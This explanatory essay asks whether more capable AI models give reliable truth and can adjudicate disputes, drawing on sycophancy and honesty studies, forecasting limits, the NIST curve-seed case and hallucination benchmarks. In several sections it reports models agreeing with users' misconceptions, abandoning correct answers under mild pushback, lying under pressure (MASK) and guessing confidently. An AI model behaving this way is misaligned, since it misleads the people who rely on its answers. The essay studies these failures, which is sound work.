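# Whether more capable AI gives reliable truth, and whether it can settle disputes

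## What reliable truth and adjudication mean for an AI system

Large language models are programs that produce text in reply to text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok run on them. People use them to write letters and computer code and, increasingly, to find out what is true. On the social network X, users type "Grok, is this true?" under one another's posts thousands of times a day, according to The Argument's *Are you there Grok?*. The claims they checked on a single day included one about the mark-up that air-conditioning firms put on refrigerant, which was true, and one that Keir Starmer and Bill Gates planned to eliminate livestock by 2030, which was false.

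This habit raises two questions. Does a more capable system reliably give true answers? *Capability* here means how well a system performs tasks, as measured by tests of knowledge, reasoning and practical work. And can such a system rule on a disagreement in a way that gives the people involved a reason to stop disagreeing? A system could be right every time and still fail to settle disputes, for reasons that have more to do with the disputants than with the system.

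### Where a model's answers come from

A developer starts with a vast collection of text and a neural network, which is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. Given a passage, the network outputs a probability for every word that might come next. The training procedure compares those probabilities with the actual next word, then adjusts the numbers slightly so that this word would get a higher probability next time. The developer repeats this across trillions of words. Text that begins "The capital of France is" nearly always continues with "Paris", so a network that predicts well ends up with something that works like knowledge of the fact, even though nobody entered it.

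This stage, pretraining, produces a program that continues documents. A later stage, post-training, turns it into one that answers questions. Human raters compare pairs of answers and pick the one they prefer. Developers usually train a second network, a preference model, to predict those picks, and then adjust the language model towards answers that the preference model scores highly. Computers replace the human raters where they can check answers automatically, such as by checking a sum or running a program's tests. Recent improvements come increasingly from post-training, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, which summarizes that year's international scientific assessment. Many chatbots also search the web or run code while they compose a reply, so an answer may rely on a page the program has just fetched.

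*Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not*, a research post from a fellowship programme at the AI company Anthropic, argues that pretraining and training on reasoning both target truth, while tuning a model to follow instructions targets preference. This is generous to pretraining, which rewards a model for matching what people wrote and so favours truth only where the writers were right. The post's evidence is also indirect. The researchers had models judge the consistency of other models' answers, then compared the scores with a public ranking of chatbots. Larger judges agreed more with the ranking if they had only been pretrained, but less if they had also been trained for chat. But the ranking is an odd measure of truth, because it comes from users' votes for the answers they like.

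There is stronger evidence for the problem with human ratings. Raters can only reward what looks good to them, and *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) measured the effect on the preference model for Anthropic's Claude 2. The preference model rated an answer that agreed with a user's misconception above a bare truthful answer 95% of the time. When the truthful answer was more helpful, the model usually rated it higher, but it still favored the agreeable answer 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. Human raters also became less reliable as the questions got harder.

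A newer study, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), examined three large collections of human ratings and found that the preferred answers were only somewhat more validating on average than the alternatives. Ties were common, and the largest differences often appeared where agreement was appropriate. Ratings therefore create pressure to agree in some cases rather than teaching flattery across the board. This pressure depends on the claim, the user, the subject and how the ratings were collected.

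### The basic terms

Suppose a model takes a quiz of 100 questions. It answers 70 correctly and 20 incorrectly, and replies "I don't know" to the other 10, which are called *abstentions*. Its *accuracy*, the share of all questions that it answers correctly, is 70%. Its *hallucination rate*, the share of wrong answers among the questions it did not get right, is 20 out of 30, or about 67%. Any partial answers would count among the 30 but not among the 20. If the model had guessed at the 10 questions it abstained on, its accuracy might have gone up a little, and it would probably have made more confident errors too.

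*Calibration* is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often its answers are right. If a well-calibrated model gives fifty answers with 90% confidence in each, about forty-five should be correct.

*Honesty* means saying what one believes, whether or not the belief is true. For practical purposes, a model's belief can be taken as the answer it gives when nothing in the conversation pushes it towards another. If training has left a model believing that Sydney is the capital of Australia, it is honest but wrong when it says so. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test that measures honesty and accuracy separately. Larger models were more accurate but no more honest, and many leading models lied readily under pressure. Developers have since replaced the models tested, so the scores are little evidence about current ones, but they do show that accuracy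 can improve without honesty improving.

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with or please the person it is talking to. In an example from *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025), a user believes that 18 − 12 = 5, and the model agrees. The paper treats gushing praise of the user as a separate behaviour, which can accompany either a right or a wrong answer.

A *verifier* is a way to check an answer without trusting whoever gave it. If a model factors 8,633 into 89 times 97, anyone with a calculator can check the answer by multiplying the two numbers.

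### Three ways for an answer to fail

A model may lack the information to answer a question, it may have the information but leave it out of its reply, or the question may have no settled answer. All three cases can produce the same fluent paragraph, so a user who looks only at the reply can easily mistake one for another.

*Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* imagines someone in 1543 asking a Latin-speaking chatbot whether Copernicus is right that the Earth goes round the Sun. One version of the chatbot concludes that he probably is, but replies that heliocentrism is false because the user is a clergyman who may get angry. A second version, trained on a great deal of church text, gives the same answer because it believes the theory is false on the Pope's authority. The first version is dishonest, while the second honestly reports a bad belief. A third version weighs astronomical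 observation against papal authority and answers that the theory might be true, depending on how well it predicts future observations. The post reserves the term "truth-seeking" for the third version's ability to reason beyond what it learned in training.

*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence from inside the networks that a model can have the right answer and then fail to give it. When a user merely asks "Are you sure?", a particular set of attention heads (components that move information from one part of the text to another) suppresses the model's original correct answer in favour of a revised one, even though the question adds no information about the subject. When a user states an opinion outright, the process is different. The opinion enters early and skews the retrieval of the answer, so it is less clear that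 the model had the right answer and failed to give it. Still, when Chen and colleagues disabled the few heads that carry the opinion, sycophancy fell substantially and factual accuracy stayed largely intact.

Then there are questions with no fact at the bottom. Whether a hot dog is a sandwich depends on what one wants the word to do. Whether a city ought to tax drivers to pay for buses is a *normative question*, one about what is good, fair or ought to be done. Facts about traffic and wages bear on it, but no measurement finishes it off. (A question whose answer exists but which nobody has yet worked out is different: there the model simply does not know.)

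These problems need different remedies. When a model lacks the answer, the remedy is a search, a better model or an admission that it doesn't have one. When a model withholds the answer, the remedy is neutral wording or different training, and a more knowledgeable model may withhold just as much. When no fact exists, people have to choose, and the useful question is how they should do so.

### Why a correct answer does not end a dispute

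*Adjudication* means deciding a dispute by a ruling that the parties are expected to accept. Suppose a landlord and a tenant disagree about who stained a carpet. The tenant describes the dispute to a chatbot, which replies that the landlord must return the deposit. Even if that reply is correct, it gives the landlord no reason to pay, because the tenant picked the chatbot, wrote the description and may have asked several times before getting that answer.

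An adjudicator has to be impartial, which here means hearing both accounts and reaching the same ruling whichever party is using the system. Sycophancy is especially damaging because a chatbot can agree with both the landlord and the tenant when each consults it separately. The adjudicator also has to give reasons, so that the losing party can tell whether the ruling was based on the photographs, the lease or a misread date.

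The parties must also have some ground for accepting the result, such as a law that binds them or a prior agreement to abide by it. People may agree that a method is reliable before they know what it will conclude, but afterward anyone who dislikes the conclusion has a motive to call the method unreliable. There must be a way to appeal to someone who did not make the original decision. Asking the same model again is a poor substitute, since it may well repeat its mistake.

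An adjudicator still needs to be accurate, even if it is impartial and the parties have agreed to accept its ruling. A coin toss can meet both of those conditions, but few people would use one to decide who stained a carpet. In *mediation*, a third party helps the disputants reach their own agreement without ruling on who is right. This requires less of an AI system because the parties keep the decision.

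A case in Matthews's *Pro-social media* shows how quickly an AI can go from answering a question to ruling on a dispute. After an immigration agent shot and killed Renee Good in her car in Minneapolis, people arguing on X asked Grok whether she had been trying to run the agent over. Grok drew on an image and eyewitness testimony and said she had not. Someone else asked whether the agent was justified in using lethal force, and Grok again said no. Many of the conservatives in the thread were unhappy with the replies. What the footage shows is a question of fact, but justification also depends on law and on judgements about reasonable fear, and neither side had agreed to let Grok decide it.

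### From Leibniz to the AI adviser

The hope that a procedure could end arguments is more than three centuries old. In the 1670s Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, the German philosopher and co-inventor of calculus, was planning a notation in which every concept would have its own sign and every compound sign would show the simpler concepts it contained. People would reason by manipulating signs according to fixed rules, as in algebra, and a fallacy would appear as an error of calculation. Couturat's *The Logic of Leibniz* (2012, first published in French in 1901) recounts how two opponents would then take up their pens, call in a friend as arbiter if they wished, and say "Let us calculate!" Leibniz called the scheme a "judge of controversies". It would have been a verifier for nearly everything, because opponents could have checked each other's reasoning without having to trust each other.

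Later readers criticized Leibniz's plan harshly. His biographer Guhrauer ranked it in 1846 almost with the philosopher's stone. In a lecture ten years later, the philosopher Adolf Trendelenburg advised keeping the notation and dropping the calculation, because concepts combine in more complicated ways than Leibniz's operations could express, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Leibniz’s Influence on 19th Century Logic*. Mathematicians now have something close to what Leibniz wanted, in programs that check a proof line by line. But better notation cannot remove one limit of the plan. Leibniz promised only what an intellect could draw "from what is given", so two people who start from different premises can both calculate perfectly and still disagree as much as before.

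The modern version of Leibniz's hope relies on trusted AI advisers instead of calculation. In *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, Goldhaber argues that people could coordinate on dangers they now only debate, including dangers from AI itself, if they trusted their AI advisers, the advisers earned that trust by using reliable methods, and different advisers shared enough method to trust one another's reasoning. Goldhaber also gives reasons for doubt, including that outsiders may be unable to confirm that the advice is wise, and that every developer will advertise its product as truthful whether or not it is.

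Matthews thinks a weaker form of this is already under way. Language models learn from much the same text and give everyone much the same answers until a user supplies context, so they may pull people towards a shared picture of the world, whereas social media pulled them apart. But a shared picture can be wrong, as Matthews's own precedent illustrates. The three American television networks of the mid-twentieth century gave their viewers a common reality, and in 1961 CBS fired the journalist Howard K. Smith for "editorializing" in favour of the Freedom Riders, the activists challenging segregation on buses.

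The psychologists Brady and Finkel, in *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse*, doubt that the pull will last. The chatbots that talked people out of conspiracy theories in experiments were designed to challenge users. A company that sells advertising wants users to stay, and ChatGPT began carrying ads in early 2026. OpenAI says the ads do not influence the answers, but Brady and Finkel reply that the pressure to keep users affects design decisions made long before the chatbot answers anyone. They argue from the history of social media and offer no measurement of a chatbot becoming more flattering after ads arrived, though the incentive they describe is real enough to watch for.

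One of Goldhaber's readers had a more basic doubt about whether smarter assistants would lead people to the truth, since people so often fail to agree now, even when they try. Goldhaber answers in *Epistemics at Scale* that many disagreements persist because people lack the time and attention to resolve them. He gives the example of "double crux", an exercise in which two people look for a single fact that would change both their minds. If they disagree about whether a lake is safe for swimming, the crux might be whether it has crocodiles. Goldhaber admits that the exercise rarely works and that people tend to give up after an hour. Preparing a case for the US Supreme Court, by contrast, takes perhaps 750 to 2,100 hours of skilled work, by a chatbot's estimate, and software agents might one day put that much effort into an ordinary argument.

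That is a good answer for disagreements like the one about the crocodiles. It is weaker for Goldhaber's other example, a belief in free markets that rests on a thousand small observations, where disproving any one of them wouldn't change the believer's mind. Goldhaber hopes that enough computation could compare those observations with an opponent's thousand, but concedes that the gap may still be too wide. Extra effort also doesn't help much when a disputant would rather not know the answer.

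### The order of the decisions

Someone reading a model's answer can start by asking what kind of question it addresses, because that determines what could settle it, if anything could. If a fact could settle it, the reader then needs to know how often models get such facts right, how often they guess, and where even the most capable ones still go wrong. The next questions are whether the model is reporting what it believes, and whether a person who could not have produced the answer can still check it. These answers together give a sound basis for deciding how far to rely on a system that knows more than its user. Disputes raise all of these problems and also involve an opponent. Disputes about public facts are the easiest to start with, since evidence can sometimes settle them. Legal disputes come next, with the model first as a judge under test and then as part of an arbitration procedure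 that the parties have agreed to. Disputes about values come last, because the disputants may agree on every fact and still disagree about what to do.

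## Sorting a question by what could settle it

Readers can sort a question by asking what would show an answer to it to be wrong. If a chatbot says that a town's bridge opened in 1931, a 1934 newspaper report of the opening would show that the answer is wrong. If it says that the bridge is ugly, it is hard to think of anything that would. This test takes a few seconds, requires no knowledge of how the model works, and sorts most questions into five classes.

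### Five classes of question

A computer can check some answers by itself. It can run tests on a program meant to sort a list, or verify that each step of a formal proof follows from the earlier ones. Greater capability helps most here, because a model can make thousands of attempts and the checker can reject the bad ones. But passing the check doesn't show that the right problem was posed. A program that sorts a customer list correctly but deletes some of the names will pass any test that looks only at the order.

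A document, measurement or photograph can correct a mistake about a recorded fact, such as the year a bridge opened. A capable model can find the document, read it even if it's in Hungarian, and notice when two registers give different years. But if a clerk wrote down the wrong year and no other record exists, the model will repeat the mistake.

For other questions, the evidence is missing or doesn't exist yet, such as who scratched a car in an unwatched car park or whether a bridge will last until 2040. Nobody can now produce evidence that would refute a false answer, so a more capable AI can only offer a better probability. A single outcome rarely shows that a probability was wrong. If a model gives the bridge a 70% chance of lasting and the town demolishes it in 2035, the forecast may still have been reasonable. Showing that a forecaster is badly calibrated takes a long run of forecasts.

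Questions of interpretation are about what a rule or a word covers, such as whether a lease's ban on pets covers a tenant's goldfish. Dictionaries, earlier disputes and the purpose of the ban can rule out some readings, such as one that allows a Great Dane, and a capable model can gather all this faster than a lawyer. Often more than one reading remains, and somebody has to choose. A tribunal's choice binds the landlord because the tribunal has authority, which a model doesn't acquire by reading legal language well.

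Whether landlords should be allowed to ban pets at all is a normative question. An answer can fail because it rests on a factual error or conflicts with something else the person believes, and a model may be very good at spotting both faults. But a tenant who puts companionship first and a landlord who puts property first can disagree even when both are well informed and consistent. Philosophers disagree about whether one of them must still be mistaken, and even those who think so have no test that the losing side would have to accept.

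These classes have little to do with difficulty. A proof can take centuries to find and still be checkable in minutes. People can also disagree for generations about a question of fairness that any child could raise.

### What more reasoning cannot supply

Two people talk alone in a room and later disagree about what one of them promised. If both versions of the conversation would have left exactly the same traces, even a cleverer reader can't tell from those traces which version is true. The reader can still judge which promise people in that position usually make, but that is a guess about people in general. The physics paper *Unpredictability, information, and chaos* says that missing information is recoverable if some archive holds it, and that the unpredictability is more fundamental the harder the archive is to consult. Private evidence is at the easy end of that scale. A company's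 unpublished test results might settle a question in an afternoon, but the remedy is to make the company disclose them, because a better model would still lack access to them. Quantum measurements are at the far end, because no archive of their outcomes exists beforehand.

In some systems, people can gather evidence but never measure precisely enough to settle a question. *The Fourth Decimal Place That Broke the Forecast* (stadolf.eth, 2026) retells how the meteorologist Edward Lorenz restarted a weather simulation in 1961 from a printout that had rounded 0.506127 to 0.506, and got completely different weather. Measurements of the real atmosphere always contain errors, and those errors grow too.

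The familiar two-week limit on forecasts dates from that decade. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, trace it to a 1966 report in which errors in an early computer model doubled every five days. If errors always doubled at that rate, measuring the starting conditions ten times more accurately would extend forecasts by about 17 days, and further improvements would keep adding more. But small errors grow faster than large ones. They begin in small, fast motions of the air and spread up to whole storms, so each improvement in measurement adds less time than the one before. According to a 2019 estimate that Vonich and Hakim cite, a tenfold improvement would extend useful forecasts in the middle latitudes to only about 15 days in total.

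AI has made forecasts better, with much less computing, but has not removed this limit. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model whose forecasts stayed skilful for 9.1 days. An older estimate held that learning to forecast from past weather would take 10³⁰ years of data, but these models learn from about 40. Hassanzadeh and colleagues attribute this to training data that leave out the smallest and fastest motions. The models learn the average effect of those motions without inheriting the errors that grow from them. Pangu-Weather, an existing AI model, has one version that steps forward a day at a time and another that steps forward an hour at a time. In the hourly version, errors grew in a way closer to what physics predicts, and forecasts were useful for 2.0 days, against 9.3 for the daily version.

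Nobody is sure how far ahead weather can be forecast. Vonich and Hakim took another AI weather model, GraphCast, and adjusted its starting conditions for dates in 2020 until its forecasts matched the weather that followed. Errors at ten days fell by 86%, and some skill lasted to 33 days. However, this method requires knowing the outcome in advance. The same starting conditions also cut a different model's errors by only 21% at best, so part of the gain probably came from cancelling GraphCast's own faults. According to a news report by Китова (2026), *Прогноз погоды на четыре месяца реален*, a team led by Wei Zhang at the University of Miami puts the theoretical limit at about 129 days, because quantum uncertainty in incoming sunlight eventually outweighs everything else.

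Sometimes a related question is easier to answer. Winn (2026) reports in *Researchers improve weather forecasts looking two to six weeks out* that a machine-learning method that corrects existing forecasts doubled the accuracy of a leading weather model at that range. The method improved forecasts of averages over a period and warnings of extremes such as floods and cold spells. A farmer may be able to learn that a fortnight next month will probably be wet, even though nobody can say whether it will rain on a particular day.

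Other questions have exact answers but no general method for finding them. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop or run for ever. If such a predictor existed, a programmer could write a second program that runs the predictor on the second program's own code, then loops for ever if the prediction is "stops" and stops if it is "loops". The prediction would be wrong either way. The proof holds however capable the predictor is, so it covers any AI that is itself a program. A model can still settle many particular cases, but it can't be guaranteed to settle every one. Running the program doesn't guarantee an answer either, because one that has been running for a year may stop tomorrow or never. Similarly, the standard axioms of mathematics neither prove nor refute the continuum hypothesis, a claim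 about the sizes of infinite sets, so no amount of deduction from those axioms will decide it.

Vague questions have a different problem, which is that nobody can say exactly where a word stops applying. If someone removes grains from a heap of sand one at a time, eventually there is no heap, but nobody can point to the grain that made the difference. A model could count the grains and report the number at which half of English speakers stop using the word "heap", but that would only be a fact about speakers. The philosopher Timothy Williamson argues that a sharp boundary exists and that people cannot know where it is. If he is right, the boundary still wouldn't help a model settle the question. In practice people replace the vague question with a precise one, as the law does when it makes adulthood begin at eighteen. Someone with the standing to do so has to decide on eighteen rather than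 seventeen.

### A question that changed class

Evidence can look missing only because nobody has worked out how to read it. In 2000 the US standards agency, NIST, published a set of elliptic curves, which are equations that software uses to sign and encrypt data. Several have the form *y*² = *x*³ − 3*x* + *b*, with the arithmetic done on remainders after division by a large prime. A badly chosen *b* could in principle make a curve easy to break. To guard against this, the standard derived *b* from a published "seed" number using a hash function, which makes it infeasible to pick a seed that gives a particular output. But someone who tried enough seeds might still find a weak curve, and the National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds without explanation. *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* (Cook, 2026) points out that it was reasonable to suspect the NSA of doing this,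 because the agency did put a backdoor into a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG.

Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) reports that Jerry Solinas of the NSA recalled hashing a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise" but had forgotten the exact words, and that the colleague who wrote the code didn't remember the details either. Steve Weis, who later joined the Anthropic team that solved the puzzle, filed a public-records request. NIST replied in 2019 that it had no relevant documents (MuckRock, *Origin of FIPS 186-4 Elliptic Curves over Prime Field SEED Parameters*). Solinas died in early 2023, and that October the cryptography engineer Filippo Valsorda announced a bounty for the answer.

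Faridi (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* that in October 2026 an Anthropic employee gave the problem to an internal research version of Claude without mentioning the joke. Claude found the answer in under half an hour. The NSA had used drand48, an ordinary random number generator, and started it from the computer's clock. Leaving out the joke may have helped, since the joke was misleading.

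Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, gives the procedure for generating the seeds. It feeds drand48 the time in seconds since the start of 1970, draws twenty bytes at a time, and tries each batch as a seed until one produces a valid curve. For the curve P-256, the starting time is 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, and the 1,842nd batch is the published seed. Valsorda wrote a separate program to follow the procedure and confirmed that it works.

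Finding the recipe took a lot of brute force, as Cook notes, and some cleverness about what to try. Anyone can check it with one short program, without trusting Claude or Anthropic. A coincidental match is also practically impossible. A seed is 160 bits long, and 1997 and 1998 together contain only about 63 million seconds. Even with thousands of batches for every second, a wrong recipe of this kind would have less than one chance in 10³⁶ of producing a given seed.

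The recipe yields roughly twice as many acceptable seeds as the NSA published. Valsorda found no good explanation for the gap, but the case against a backdoor doesn't depend on one. Even if the agency could have chosen any second in those two years and any of the first 16 candidates that followed, it would have had about a billion options, and the attack that worried some cryptographers needed about a trillion times as many. Cook also concludes that Solinas, who has since died, acted in good faith. That is very probably right, but a program can't check it because it is a claim about his intentions.

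The discovery also depended on how the NSA made the seeds. Since drand48 always produces the same output from the same starting number, the published seeds were evidence of how they were made. If Solinas had rolled dice, the seeds would have looked just as random and no model could have shown where they came from.

### One dispute, four kinds of answer

Everyday disputes usually fall into more than one class. For example, a builder agrees to finish a house extension by 31 October and to pay the client $200 for each day after that. The contract gives the builder extra time for days lost to "exceptional weather". The builder finishes on 20 November, 20 days late. The client wants $4,000, but the builder blames the rain. They describe the dispute to a chatbot, which replies that the builder owes $2,400.

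Part of that figure depends on how many days it rained. Either party can look up the nearest weather station's records, which show rain on 11 days in October. The station is a few miles away and may have missed a shower, but the builder's site diary can help fill any gaps. The number of rainy days is a recorded fact, so a model with access to the records should get it right.

Whether the work would have finished on time without the rain is harder to settle, because nobody can observe what would have happened in a dry October. The roof tiles also arrived late, so on some of the wet days the roofers would have had nothing to do anyway. The chatbot attributed eight days of the delay to rain and charged for the other twelve. A more capable model could make better use of the delivery notes and text messages, but its answer should still be a range. If the rain delayed the work by between six and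 nine days, the bill is between $2,200 and $2,800.

The dispute also depends on what "exceptional" means in the contract. It could mean bad enough to stop work, which is the meaning the chatbot's answer used. It could also mean unusual for the time of year, and if a normal October there has nine wet days, eleven is hardly unusual. On that reading the builder gets no extra time and owes the full $4,000. More weather data wouldn't show which reading is correct. The parties could agree on one, or take the clause to whoever has the authority to interpret it.

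Finally, the builder complains that the penalty is unfair because the delay cost the client only about $50 a day, or $600 over twelve days. The client answers that the builder signed the contract and priced the job accordingly. They could agree about the weather, the late tiles and the wording of the contract, and still disagree about whether it is fair to insist on the penalty. That is a normative question, separate from the legal question of whether a court would enforce the clause.

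The reply "$2,400" combines a looked-up number, an estimate, a choice between readings and a judgement about fairness, so all four appear equally certain. A client who thinks the total is wrong can't tell from it which part to challenge. The two sides would do better to ask for four separate answers. They could then check the rainfall themselves, argue about the tiles with the delivery notes in front of them, and bargain only over the daily rate.

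## Measuring how often a model is right and how often it guesses

Testers can look up recorded facts beforehand, such as the number of rainy days last October. They can therefore ask a model thousands of questions about such facts and count the right answers. But if they count only right answers, guessing never lowers the model's score, and the score doesn't show how many answers were wrong.

In November 2025, Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, launched AA-Omniscience, a benchmark that also counts wrong answers. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025, *AA-Omniscience*). A program running on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and dropped or reworded ambiguous ones. Jackson and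 colleagues also tried the questions on leading models to make sure they were hard. The models answer from memory, without web search, under instructions that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer.

One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. "24.8" is right. "25" is partially right, "28.0" is wrong, and "I'm not certain" is an abstention. A right answer earns a point, a wrong one loses a point, and the other two score nothing. If a model gives *c* right answers and *i* wrong ones to *N* questions, then:

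accuracy = *c* / *N*

hallucination rate = *i* / (*N* − *c*)

net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / *N*

The net score runs from −100 to 100, and zero means as many wrong answers as right ones.

### Two good models that behave differently

In December 2026 the leader was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at its maximum effort setting, which lets it reason longest before answering. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives its accuracy as 79% and its net score as 67. Out of every 100 questions, it got 79 right and 12 wrong, and on the other 9 it abstained or answered in part. Its hallucination rate was therefore 12 out of the 21 questions it didn't get right, or about 57%. The published accuracy and net score are rounded, so the true rate could be from 51% to 63%. Leaving partial answers aside, 79 of its 91 answers were right, or 87%.

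Google's Gemini 4 Argon knows much less and hardly ever guesses. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), its accuracy was 48% and its hallucination rate 4%. It gave about 2 wrong answers per 100 questions, so about 96% of the answers it gave were right.

The table adds Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5. The figures for wrong answers, the share right, Fable's hallucination rate and Opus's accuracy are calculated from the formulas.

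| Model (effort setting) | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions | Share of given answers that were right | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | about 57% | 12 | 87% | 67 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 11% | 5 | 93% | 54 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | about 65% | 50% | 17 | 79% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 4% | 2 | 96% | 46 |

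Whether a user should prefer Fable or Argon depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. The net score gives the harm of a wrong answer the same weight as the good of a right one. If a wrong answer instead does *k* times as much harm as a right answer does good, 100 questions are worth 79 − 12*k* with Fable and 48 − 2*k* with Argon. The two values are equal when *k* is about 3.

Someone trying to identify a half-remembered film loses almost nothing from a wrong title, and a programmer who runs the suggested code will often see at once that it fails. Fable is the better choice for both. For a nurse looking up a dose, or a lawyer adding an unchecked citation to a court filing, a wrong answer would do far more harm than three right answers would do good, so Argon is the better choice. Around the break-even point, Carbon does slightly better than either.

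This calculation ignores the downside of abstaining. Argon leaves about half the questions without a full answer, so it suits people who have a reference book or a colleague to turn to. For someone with nowhere else to look, an answer with an 87% chance of being right may be much better than none.

Comparing Fable's 87% with Argon's 96% is also unfair, because the two figures cover different sets of questions. Argon answered only about half the questions, presumably those it was most likely to get right. Fable may have been just as reliable on that half and made its mistakes on the questions Argon declined, but we can't tell from the published totals.

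Even the size of Fable's lead depends on how accuracy and hallucination are weighted. The firm's overall measure of capability, the Intelligence Index, gives up to 10 points for accuracy on this test and up to 5 for a low hallucination rate (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Fable earns about 10.0 of those 15 points and Argon 9.6, so Fable's 21-point lead in net score almost disappears.

### A year of improvement, and a change of questions

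At launch, Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score, 4.8, and only three of the 36 models gave more right answers than wrong ones. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that Google's Gemini 3 Pro soon raised the record to 13. It answered 54% of the questions correctly, but its hallucination rate was 88%, meaning it gave wrong answers to 88% of the remaining questions, or about 40% of the total. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* reports the 54% and 88% figures but mistakenly describes the 88% as a share of all the model's answers.

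Google's next version, Gemini 3.1 Pro, raised its net score mostly by guessing less. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* puts its hallucination rate at about 50%, 38 points lower than its predecessor's. Its accuracy was 55%, almost the same as before. Those two figures imply a net score a little above 30, more than double its predecessor's. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that by September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached a net score of 43, with an accuracy of 63%.

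In October the firm replaced the test with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. It removed the 600 questions it had published and those that had become too easy, corrected ambiguous or wrong ones, and added new ones. Artificial Analysis warns that scores on the two versions are not directly comparable. The same Argon model had a hallucination rate of 15% and a net score of 42 on the old questions, but a rate of 4% and a net score of 46 on the new ones. GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate barely moved, from 51% to 50%. Flawed questions in the old set may have made Argon look worse than it was. The grading may also have affected the results, because a language model grades the answers and version 1.1 uses a different one from the original paper.

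So the rise from 13 to Fable's 67 doesn't measure a year's progress. The rise from 13 to 43 is a safer comparison because both scores come from the original test. Most models scored lower on version 1.1 than on the original, so the change of questions probably hides some of the later improvement.

### Bigger models know more but don't always guess less

Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, usually publish each model's size, measured by the number of adjustable values in its network. Jackson and colleagues found that accuracy rose clearly with size among these models, but larger models did not consistently have lower hallucination rates. Learning more facts and learning not to guess seem to be partly separate abilities.

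Very small models can have some of the lowest hallucination rates. On version 1.1, LFM3-1.7B, which has under two billion adjustable values, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%. On an earlier leaderboard from Artificial Analysis, the even smaller MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest, at 1%. A model can easily get a low rate by answering very few questions. If it declined every question, its hallucination rate and net score would both be zero, and that net score would have ranked fourth at launch.

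A low hallucination rate doesn't make a model's answers reliable either. At launch, Claude 4.5 Haiku had an accuracy of 16% and one of the lowest hallucination rates, 26%. GPT-5 at high effort had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%. Out of every 100 questions, Haiku gave 16 right answers and about 22 wrong ones, so 42% of its answers were right. GPT-5 gave 39 right answers and about 49 wrong ones, so 44% of its answers were right. Haiku gave fewer wrong answers because it answered fewer questions, but the answers it gave were no more likely to be right than GPT-5's. To judge whether to believe an answer, a user needs to know the share of given answers that are right, which has to be calculated from the accuracy and the hallucination rate together.

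More time to reason doesn't reliably reduce guessing. Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate was 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort. Fable's rate stayed between about 57% and 59% across its top three effort settings.

### Checking a model's stated confidence

A model can also answer and say how sure it is, which is more useful than a bare choice between answering and abstaining, provided that the numbers mean something. To measure calibration, a tester asks for a confidence with every answer, groups the answers by that confidence, and compares it with how many in each group were right. Here is an invented example with 100 answers:

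| Average stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 48 | 80% | 15 points |
| 75% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 15 points |
| 55% | 10 | 5 | 50% | 5 points |

Averaging the gaps, with each group weighted by its number of answers, gives 0.6 × 15 + 0.3 × 15 + 0.1 × 5 = 14 points. This is the *expected calibration error*, which would be zero for a perfectly calibrated model. The model in the example is overconfident, but its confidence levels are still somewhat informative, because the answers it was surest of were right most often.

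Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, measured how often eleven open-weight models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters were right and how often they guessed. The models took two multiple-choice tests: ARC-Challenge, which has school science questions, and TruthfulQA, where common misconceptions lead to wrong options. The right option came first in all 817 TruthfulQA questions, so a model that always picked the first option would have scored 100%. Shen noticed this before running the test and shuffled the options.

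Calibration was generally better in the larger models. In the Qwen2.5 family, the smallest model was right on 34% of the science questions and had a calibration error of 50 points, while the largest was right on 92% and had an error of 2 points. Stated confidence hardly changed with size. Its median was between 80% and 100% for every model on both tests, even though the small models were usually wrong and the large ones usually right. Calibration therefore improved because accuracy rose towards that confidence, which doesn't show that the larger models were better judges of their own knowledge.

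If that is the reason, good calibration on easy questions shouldn't carry over to hard ones, and it didn't. On TruthfulQA, the same large Qwen model was right only 79% of the time, and its calibration error was 13 points. The study tested only small models on multiple-choice questions, so it doesn't show whether the largest current models also state about the same confidence regardless of the question.

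Good calibration can also be useless for spotting mistakes. A model that is right nine times in ten and always says "90%" is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same whether an answer is right or wrong. To test for this, Shen measured how often a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Chance would give 50%. Google's Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters was right on 89% of the science questions but scored 51% on this measure. The best such score for any model on either test was 66%.

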